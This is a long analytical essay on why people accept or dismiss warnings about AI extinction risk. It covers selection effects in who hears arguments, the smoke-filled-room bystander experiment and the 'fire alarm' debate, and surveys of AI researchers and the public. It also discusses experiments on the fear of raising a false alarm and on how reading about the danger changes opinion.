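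For example, suppose 1,000 people hear about AI risk and 100 of them are unusually receptive. Each round convinces 90% of the receptive people who hear it and 20% of the others.

| Round | People who hear it | People it convinces | Share convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |
| 2 | 270 | 117 | 43% |
| 3 | 117 | 80 | 68% |

The arguments seem to get stronger only because the audience has changed. Believers can truthfully say that most people who have heard all three rounds agree with them, but if all 1,000 people had stayed to the end, only 80 would have accepted every round.

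Trammell thought the effect was worse for a long, imprecise argument in which each step sounds plausible. If an argument has ten steps and 90% of people accept each one, independently of the others, only 35% accept them all. The other 65% object to different steps, and almost everyone else rejects each objection. Believers feel very secure because every sceptic they meet seems to have made an obvious mistake. But if each step has an independent 90% chance of being true, the whole argument has only a 35% chance of being sound, and the sceptics are right to doubt it.

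Yampolskiy quoted a similar complaint from Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of conditions and that the failure of any one would prevent the disaster. Yampolskiy answers that there are many routes to dangerous AI, including someone building it on purpose. Three independent routes, each with a 35% chance of disaster, would together give a 73% chance. So Shermer's objection, though strong if catastrophe requires one particular chain of events, is much weaker if it can happen in several unrelated ways.

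Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy used the filter to explain why sceptical arguments that they considered very poor still carry authority in public. They thought people may drop out of the discussion at a step where they had no good reason to. Trammell was warning believers against overconfidence. He expected that most randomly chosen people would not be convinced even if they were made to hear all the arguments. The filter alone doesn't show who is right, because impatient people would stop listening to a sound argument too. But if the argument is sound, most randomly chosen people who heard all of it should agree with it.

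Sceptics go through a filter too. Someone who gives up on AI risk after the first round may go on to read critics of AI hype, whose more detailed arguments few believers know. Each side can then see correctly that the other hasn't read its best material, but wrongly conclude that this is why they disagree. In the example, the second round would have convinced only about a fifth of the 730 people who left after the first.

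Some people are ignorant of AI risk because they already disagree that it's serious. This makes surveys of what people know hard to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with safety research and what they believed about the risk, but a link between the two wouldn't show which came first.

A participant in the discussion of *But have they engaged with the arguments* agreed that poor criticism of a claim is some evidence for it, but thought selection effects were so strong that arguments could provide only limited evidence. That seems too pessimistic about people who deliberately look for the best case on each side. After years of public argument, they can find the strongest objections without waiting for a believer to mention them.

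### The smoke-filled room

People who know the arguments may still judge the danger by watching everyone else. Latane and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, described an experiment in which students filled in questionnaires while the room slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one in ten reported it. Alex (2008), in *The Smoke-Filled Room*, quotes the psychologists' description of the other nine, who coughed, rubbed their eyes and kept working for the full six minutes.

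If students in groups had behaved as they did alone, at least one of the three would have reported the smoke 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%, as expected if each student had about a 15% chance of reporting it. The samples were small, but the difference is very large.

Eliezer Yudkowsky used the experiment in a 2017 essay to argue that there is "no fire alarm" for AGI. Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, summarised and criticised his argument. Yudkowsky thought the students were showing pluralistic ignorance, because each tried to look calm and saw the others looking calm. In his view, a fire alarm helps mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected no advance in AI to have that effect before AGI arrived, so people who wait for one would wait too long.

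Grace agreed that people suppress their caution because they are ashamed to look afraid, but she doubted that fire alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even while an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace suspected that alarms get people out of buildings partly because an authority has already decided that everyone must leave, which gives people a reason to go other than fear.

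Grace also argued that societies often come to take a danger seriously without a single alarm. A few scientists worried about the ozone layer and investigated. After a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported their hypothesis, several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, began with a few researchers and led to an international conference, although other scientists opposed them throughout. AI researchers had also come to see a serious risk from AI without an alarm. She concluded that embarrassment slows a group's response but doesn't prevent it.

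Her examples also have a weakness, because people are more likely to remember dangers that somebody eventually took seriously than warnings that everyone was too embarrassed to give. A reader of her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that Yudkowsky could accept that most risks have no fire alarm, since the lack of one was what worried him. People still disagree about whether concern can grow fast enough. The ozone layer thinned slowly, so gradual concern left time to act, but it might not if AI improved very quickly.

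Other research on bystanders is more encouraging. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular misconceptions, quotes a study of video recordings from three places which found that at least one bystander intervened in about 90% of public conflicts, and that someone was more likely to help when more people were present. But each person may still be unlikely to help, since in a crowd of 20, someone will step in 90% of the time even if each person has only an 11% chance of doing so. A fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than a little smoke or the signs of danger from AI.

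Pluralistic ignorance can also make people overestimate a danger. In a community where most people expect catastrophe, a doubter may keep quiet for fear of seeming complacent, see that everyone else looks worried, and conclude that nobody else has doubts. Hidden fear is also not evidence of real danger. Grace suggested that shame might also partly explain why people are relaxed about spiders, or about a conspiracy theory in which politicians drink children's blood. In the original experiment, the students who stayed in their seats were in no danger from a fire.

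### How hiding a worry misleads other people

The students who stayed in the smoky room may have been frightened and hidden it, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. Grace reports that Latane and Darley preferred something closer to the second explanation, and that the students who stayed said they hadn't thought it was really smoke. Both explanations could be true, because students who hid their fear could have led others to sincerely believe there was no danger.

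Suppose Priya, a new researcher, thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She assumes that each of her five colleagues, independently, would have a 50% chance of mentioning the danger if it were serious and a 10% chance if it weren't. None of them mentions it, so her estimate falls to 1.3%. But if they are all hiding their opinions, and each has only a 10% chance of speaking up even if the danger is serious, then their silence isn't evidence either way, and she should have stayed at 20%.

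The next person to join the group after Priya will see six calm colleagues instead of five. Priya isn't hiding anything, so she would say 1.3% even in an anonymous survey. Anonymous surveys can therefore reveal what people are concealing, but not how far earlier concealment has changed sincere beliefs.

Ignorance also makes it easier for experts to conceal their views, because an audience that doesn't know the arguments is less able to press an expert who avoids them. Such an audience is also more likely to judge a warning by how strange it sounds, which makes speaking honestly riskier. Experts who have decided to say nothing have less reason to keep up with the subject, and after a few years they may no longer have an informed opinion.

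Telling Priya what her colleagues privately believe could bring her estimate back up to 20%, whereas teaching her more about AI wouldn't correct her mistake about them. A published survey might correct the same mistake across a whole profession. Grace similarly suggested that worried people could cite the median AI researcher's 5% estimate of catastrophe, so they wouldn't have to rely on their own judgement alone.

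## What surveys of experts and the public show

If people dismiss AI risk because they don't know the arguments, those who know them should be more worried. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found a weak version of this pattern among people who work on AI.

### Who knows the arguments

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. The survey's "experts" therefore include students and engineers with a year's experience.

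Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety:

- The *alignment problem* is the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want.
- *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.
- *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.
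- *Coherent extrapolated volition* is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's abstract misstates one of these results. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew more than the name, and an unknown number of the other 63% had heard the name.

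People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 43% had little or no familiarity with empirical risk minimization, a standard concept in machine learning theory, but that does not mean they were ignorant of machine learning.

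Most respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper, 78% in the abstract). But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a risk can deserve concern even if people overstate it. At least 19% agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", which is harder to reconcile unless they had in mind catastrophes that don't require AGI. Respondents could also agree that researchers should be concerned without committing to do anything themselves.

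### Does learning cause concern?

The better respondents knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. With only 111 respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be from −0.05 to −0.40.

Field found larger differences on some questions. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest, but the familiar group contained only about 25 people. Those familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to expect future AIs to be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%), though this smaller gap could easily be chance in a sample this small.

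Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlation doesn't establish that, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their career. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, or at most ten people, and they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated. They averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, while everyone else averaged about 3.3.

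Suppose all ten knew instrumental convergence well, as did 13 other people whose opinions were no different from those of colleagues who didn't know it. The 23 people who knew the term would then average 2.5 and the other 88 would average 3.3, which gives a correlation of about −0.25. Safety researchers' knowledge of their own field's vocabulary could therefore produce the whole result, even if learning the term changed nobody's mind.

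Field also ran a small experiment that avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents one of four passages to read: an excerpt in which Stuart Russell explains the alignment problem, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the rise could have been due to chance, and the passages had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The results suggest that a few minutes of reading doesn't greatly change experts' opinions.

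Some of the written comments look like informed disagreement. One respondent objected to extrapolating from a graph because Moore's law, extended far enough, would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Only 27% of the sample thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. A researcher who has thought about those methods and expects them to stall doesn't need the terms explained, although the forecast may still be wrong.

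### Two dates for nearly the same event

The 2023 AI Impacts survey, the largest in the series, had 2,778 participating researchers. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast for the question about tasks gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. The question about occupations produced a date of 2116, 69 years later. The survey that Scott Alexander wrote about also produced a much later date for occupations than for tasks.

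Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too, so the date given for occupations should be no later than the date given for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves to produce the gap. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the difference must come from the questions themselves.

Respondents who got the occupations question were first asked to forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that thinking about "every task" doesn't. Only respondents who got the tasks question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Grace and colleagues said they did not know which difference mattered. The gap was even wider in the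 2022 round, at 104 years.

The way the researchers combined the answers may also widen the gap. They averaged everyone's probability curves and treated "never" as a date 100 million years away. If 40% of respondents thought that full automation of all jobs would never happen, the other 60% would have to reach an average of 83% before the combined forecast reached 50%, but only 17% for it to reach 10%. The survey's 10% dates were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations. A minority of firm doubters could therefore account for much of the 69-year gap between the 50% dates.

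The format of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of existing, and the overall answer was 17 years. They asked the other half for the probability at fixed dates, and those answers implied 34 years.

These differences show that many researchers had no firm date in mind, and only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. But someone who thinks human-level AI will probably come this century, and hasn't tried to be more exact, could sincerely give either date. The 69-year gap is therefore good evidence that respondents lacked precise beliefs about timing, but weaker evidence that they had no view on whether AI would be transformative.

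### Do the extinction estimates mean anything?

Answers about catastrophe depended less on the wording. Grace and colleagues asked about it in four ways, and between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

| What respondents put a probability on | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence having an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 38% |
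| AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same outcome within 100 years | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the 51% should be no higher than the 47%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that some people found a specific story more convincing than a general possibility. The 100-year limit lowered the share, as it should.

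One person who replied to Bensinger thought such numbers mean very little. In this view, most machine-learning researchers have no real belief that a probability of extinction would describe. They distrust abstract arguments that lack direct evidence, so they don't consider extinction when they make decisions. They haven't thought through any number they write down, so it would be a mistake to accuse them of ignoring their own 10%.

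Grace and colleagues cite a study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but nobody gave them the same test.

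The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This isn't very informative, because 5% may just be what people write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The change in the average is more informative. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, two widely publicised open letters warned about advanced AI, one of them about extinction. If researchers were repeating whatever they had last read, their estimates should have risen. Instead, the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the forecast arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The 2023 round included more conferences, but researchers from the original two gave similar answers to the rest.

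People who had thought more about the question also gave higher estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. As with Field's correlation, this could mean that thinking raises concern or that concerned people think more. Grace and colleagues also report that 71% of those who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. Those figures are probably wrong, because they would leave almost nobody else in the survey above 10%.

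The reply to Bensinger is partly right. A researcher's "10%" may mean anything from serious worry to a polite reluctance to say zero, so it would be unwise to multiply it by eight billion lives and accuse the researcher of hypocrisy. But the answers are not random, and other questions in the same survey don't require a probability. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, up from about half in 2016, and 54% called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39%. Respondents still didn't generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems, so the gap Scott Alexander noticed remains.

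Another possibility is that worried researchers were more likely to respond. About 15% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. Grace and colleagues offered $50, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. People working in industry and highly cited researchers were less likely to respond, but seniority made little difference to the answers. This makes a large bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows what the nonrespondents believe.

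### What researchers name as their biggest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticised the AI Impacts surveys for putting extinction in respondents' minds by asking how likely it is. They argued that asking scientists for predictions hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are, and excludes other ways of thinking about risk.

In the summer of 2024, 99,516 people who had published AI papers were invited to take an unpaid survey. About 5% completed it, and 4,260 responses were usable. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Among the 3,718 people who wrote something, the most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while only 3.4% named existential risk.

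O'Donovan and colleagues called this a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive. But their categories separate existential risk from overlapping worries, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most about 10%. Asking for only one worry also biases the results, because it hides respondents' other worries. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 5% chance might well name misinformation.

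The 3.4% therefore doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. It does show that extinction isn't at the front of most researchers' minds, which helps to explain why they rarely talk about it, even if they don't fear embarrassment. Even among respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were much more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

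### Knowledge and concern among the public

AI researchers are less worried than the public about the overall balance of risks and benefits, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance made people complacent. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 9% of AI researchers thought the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among the public, 36% did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, a view shared by fewer than 1% of researchers. The two groups agreed on the three most common harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the researchers came from many countries and answered a year later.

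O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which included 1,013 AI experts. The experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Someone can therefore be optimistic about AI and still think it needs more regulation.

Placing people on a single scale from hope to fear may hide the main difference between experts and the public. In a separate study summarised by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Scientists were also more likely to be simply positive (21% against 4%) and less likely to be sceptical (10% against 25%). Experts therefore seem to have a stronger sense of AI's potential for both benefit and harm.

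In a 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of American voters, the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned than those who hadn't. Grace and colleagues observed that AI researchers, who have far more experience with it, were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. Using a chatbot may reassure people because it is helpful and makes silly mistakes, while researchers have more reason to think about what its successors will do. People who were already unworried may also have been quicker to try AI.

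The share of people worldwide who say AI products offer more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anxiety about AI also rose, so people are not simply becoming calmer as they get used to it.

### Why people reject the extinction warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many prominent AI scientists signed it. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers, and sorted the comments of the 31% who disagreed, a little over 300 people. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives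 these as the main reasons:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Some of these people clearly hadn't come across the usual arguments about AI risk, since they wrote that AI can only do what people program it to do, or that it could not be dangerous without emotions. But claims that AI will stay under control or isn't capable of harm account for at most about 14% of the comments, so on this evidence plain misunderstanding explains only a minority of the disagreement.

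The most common reason was that other problems matter more. Someone can know the arguments and accept that the risk from AI is real but still put climate change first. Rethink Priorities pointed out that comparing AI with nuclear war, as the statement does, makes this objection likely, and that people who reject the comparison might still support action on AI. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

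Comments that AI is not a threat yet are harder to classify. Many people went from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now" without saying why there would be time to respond later. They may have had a reason they didn't write down, or may never have considered the question. One person knew the warning but had learned to discount it, recalling a paper they wrote in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity and remarking that 39 years later it hadn't.

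However, the reasons people give for their opinions may not be the real causes. Someone who dismisses the risk because their friends do can easily think of a respectable reason when answering a survey.

### What people think others believe

Many AI researchers apply the ignorance explanation to people who worry about AI risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Only 17% said "not much" or "hardly at all". A researcher who attributes concern to misunderstanding may expect to look ignorant for expressing it, even though the typical colleague puts the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

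To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey would need to ask researchers for their own estimate of the risk and their guess at their colleagues' average estimate. It would then need to find that the guesses were too low. Grace and colleagues came close by asking respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of high-level machine intelligence. Of the respondents, 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". But the question didn't cover the direction of the disagreement or views about risk, so the answers can't show whether researchers underestimate each other's worry.

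The Forecasting Research Institute has asked experts to predict one another's answers in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The results are easy to misread, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* shows. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had followed the "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate could still answer 23% if they expect that share of the panel to judge it rapid.

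### What anonymity can and cannot show

Anonymity is the simplest protection against insincere forecasts. Grace and colleagues sent each researcher a private link and promised to anonymise the results, and Field collected no personal information. Respondents had little reason to fear that colleagues would learn their answers, so it is unlikely that most AI researchers privately expect catastrophe and lied about it in these surveys. They may well be more candid there than in public, but nobody has measured the difference, which would require asking some researchers, chosen at random, to answer under their own names.

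Respondents may still have reasons to misstate their views in an anonymous survey. Journalists and politicians will read the average, so someone might give a low estimate to protect the field from regulation or a high one to encourage regulation. Some people won't trust a promise of anonymity when the survey comes with a personal link. Others may ignore the email because they find the subject embarrassing.

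Comparing people with different interests gives a rough test for motivated belief, which anonymity can't reveal. If working for an AI company encouraged comforting beliefs, people in industry should give lower estimates of extinction than academics, but in the 2023 survey both had a median of 5%. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. The medians are also not strong evidence, because people in industry were less likely to respond, and those who did may have been unusually willing to think about the subject.

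Researchers who study sensitive subjects such as racism and drug use have a stronger method, the list experiment. Half of the respondents see four harmless statements, and the other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 50% must agree with the sensitive one. If only 40% agree with it when asked directly, about 10% of respondents are hiding their opinion.

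This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one statement, a list experiment with 2,000 people has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so it could barely detect that 10% were hiding something. The margin would be about 6 points with O'Donovan's 4,260 respondents, but 37 points with Field's 111, which is too wide to be useful.

A coin toss can protect respondents in a similar way. They toss the coin in private, say yes if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, 50 of those 60 points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true answer is yes for 20% of people.

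Field, Grace and O'Donovan used neither method. Either method could reveal hidden worry as well as hidden doubt. This matters among safety researchers and at AI companies, where people may be embarrassed to say the risk is small.

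## Experiments on informing people and on the fear of a false alarm

It is hard to tell from a survey whether someone who seems calm about AI is hiding a worry or doesn't have one. Experiments can make this easier to tell, because researchers can ask people to imagine holding a particular belief and then vary only how much voicing it would harm them. They can also give people new information and measure whether their concern changes.

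### Warning with and without a name

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants in total, on the drawbacks of voicing a belief. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts on biological risk who saw a 5% chance of an extremely dangerous new virus emerging within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine. Without the vaccine, the virus would kill millions of people, but if it never emerged, the money would be wasted.

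Half of the participants would have to warn under their own names, and the other half could warn anonymously. Everyone read that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. Worry about blame averaged 4.12 in the named group and 2.90 in the anonymous group.

Ignorance and disagreement can't explain the difference, because all the participants were asked to imagine holding the same belief. This makes the study the most direct test of understating so far. But the effect was moderate, at 0.69 points on a seven-point scale, and even the people who had to give their names leaned slightly towards warning. Someone who cared only about credit and blame would usually keep quiet about a 5% risk, so these participants presumably cared about the millions of lives too.

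Another study tested whether people fear blame more when the danger is unlikely. It asked 539 Americans to imagine a dangerous storm. For some, the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and for the others, it had a 99% chance of killing one million, so the expected number of deaths was almost the same (1,000,000 and 990,000). Those with the unlikely storm were more willing to make a hypothetical payment of a quarter of a month's income to warn anonymously instead of publicly (3.67 compared with 3.24). When 381 Chinese participants answered the same questions, they were more willing to pay than the Americans, whichever storm they imagined.

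The pattern also appeared among 498 elected local officials in the United States, who imagined writing a newspaper article about a threat to their town's revenue. They preferred anonymity more strongly when the threat was a 1% chance of losing $100 million than when it was a 99% chance of losing $1 million. The difference was only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

### What AI researchers expect

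One of the ten studies was about AI. Caviola and colleagues asked 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI over the next five years. One risk was severe but unlikely, the other was moderately severe but likely, and both were equally important to prepare for. The respondents worried more about being criticized for raising the unlikely risk (3.56 compared with 2.96).

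So AI researchers recognise the incentive to keep quiet, but this result doesn't show that they do keep quiet, because it covers only the criticism they expected. In the virus study, people who had to give their names were both more afraid of blame and less willing to warn, which suggests a link between the two. Applying that link to AI researchers means assuming that they would react to the fear as members of the public did.

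Real researchers might react more strongly than the participants in the online study, who lost nothing by warning about an imaginary virus. Researchers have to face the same colleagues for years. They may also doubt that anyone in power will listen, which nobody in the virus study did.

There are also reasons to expect a weaker reaction. Caviola and colleagues found that people are much more likely to warn about an unlikely disaster if others have already done so, since they would share the blame for a false alarm. In a simulation, a few early warners could set off a cascade of warnings. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives have signed the 2023 statement about extinction, so a researcher who speaks up now would be joining many others.

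The participants in the virus study had to imagine believing in a 5% risk, which is also the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction. The experiments therefore suggest that some researchers with ordinary estimates say less in public than they believe. The experiments can't show how many, because *Crying wolf* assigned participants their beliefs instead of measuring them. They also give little reason to think that researchers understate the risk in anonymous surveys, since anonymity made people more willing to speak.

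### Whether the fear is justified

People get blamed for warning of a disaster that never comes. Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justified if the disaster hadn't happened, even though the person giving the warning couldn't have known whether it would. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake.

Participants were also more willing to warn when they could point to objective evidence, as an astronomer can with an approaching asteroid. The case for extinction from AI depends heavily on arguments about systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher who makes it is asking people to trust their judgement.

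People blamed someone less for a false alarm, and trusted them more, if that person had said how likely the risk was. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington similarly found that people were more likely to trust and follow weather warnings that included a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Tetlock thought that forecasters use vague phrases to protect their reputations, but saying "I think there's a 5% chance" may protect someone warning of an unlikely disaster better than saying "this could kill us all".

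Fear of a false alarm isn't always selfish. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* gives the example of a shepherd who would lose 100 times as much to a wolf as he would by giving a warning, so shouting is worthwhile for him whenever the chance of a wolf is above 1%. His neighbours have less at stake, and coming to help is worthwhile for them only if the chance is above 10%. If he shouts at every 5% chance, he is being honest and sensible, but the neighbours will learn to stay at home, even when he is nearly certain. He might therefore keep quiet about the 5% cases to save his credibility. Anonymity wouldn't help him, because the neighbours would learn to ignore anonymous shouts too.

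### Reading about the danger

If people neglect AI risk because they don't know about it, telling them should make them more concerned. The increase should be largest among those who knew least, and it should last.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

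The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, as the ignorance explanation predicts. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, which could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. These effects are small, but five headlines contain little information, and many participants had probably seen similar ones already.

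The participants also rated catastrophe as less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which is a reasonable opinion. But when they rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, they gave catastrophe about the same score as the immediate harms. Someone who had thought about what human extinction means would be unlikely to rate it the same as misinformation, unless the scale left no room to put it higher. The participants seem either to have answered without much thought or not to know what would follow if the warnings were right, and a headline probably wouldn't correct either problem.

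A longer text had a clearer effect in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The study mainly tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. To check that reading could change opinions at all, the researchers also gave 100 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. They kept the answers of the 97 who passed a comprehension test.

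Afterwards, the readers had a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a change than no change, but not how large the change was. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for views of AI's effect on society and 37 for confidence in testing.

The result for testing is less certain than it looks, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading. Every participant got them in the same order, so the later questions may simply have prompted more doubt. They asked the same question about society both times. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the reading changed people's belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief closest to the usual arguments for extinction.

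### Newcomers at a public talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compared people who already knew the arguments with people who didn't, a comparison Hou and colleagues didn't make. The event was a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes answering counterarguments from an interviewer, Greg Kestin, and another 13 taking questions from the audience.

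Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% didn't change their answer.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
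|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their minds most, as the ignorance explanation predicts. But it also predicts that they would start out less worried than people who knew the arguments, and before the talk, familiarity had no significant relationship with the estimates. Afterwards, the people who knew least gave higher estimates.

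The audience had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, so newcomers who found the idea silly had probably stayed at home. There was no control group, and some people may have given higher numbers because they felt it was expected of them. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper.

### Which warnings make people want to act

People may learn about a danger and still do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The study tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

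Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The existential risk messages ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

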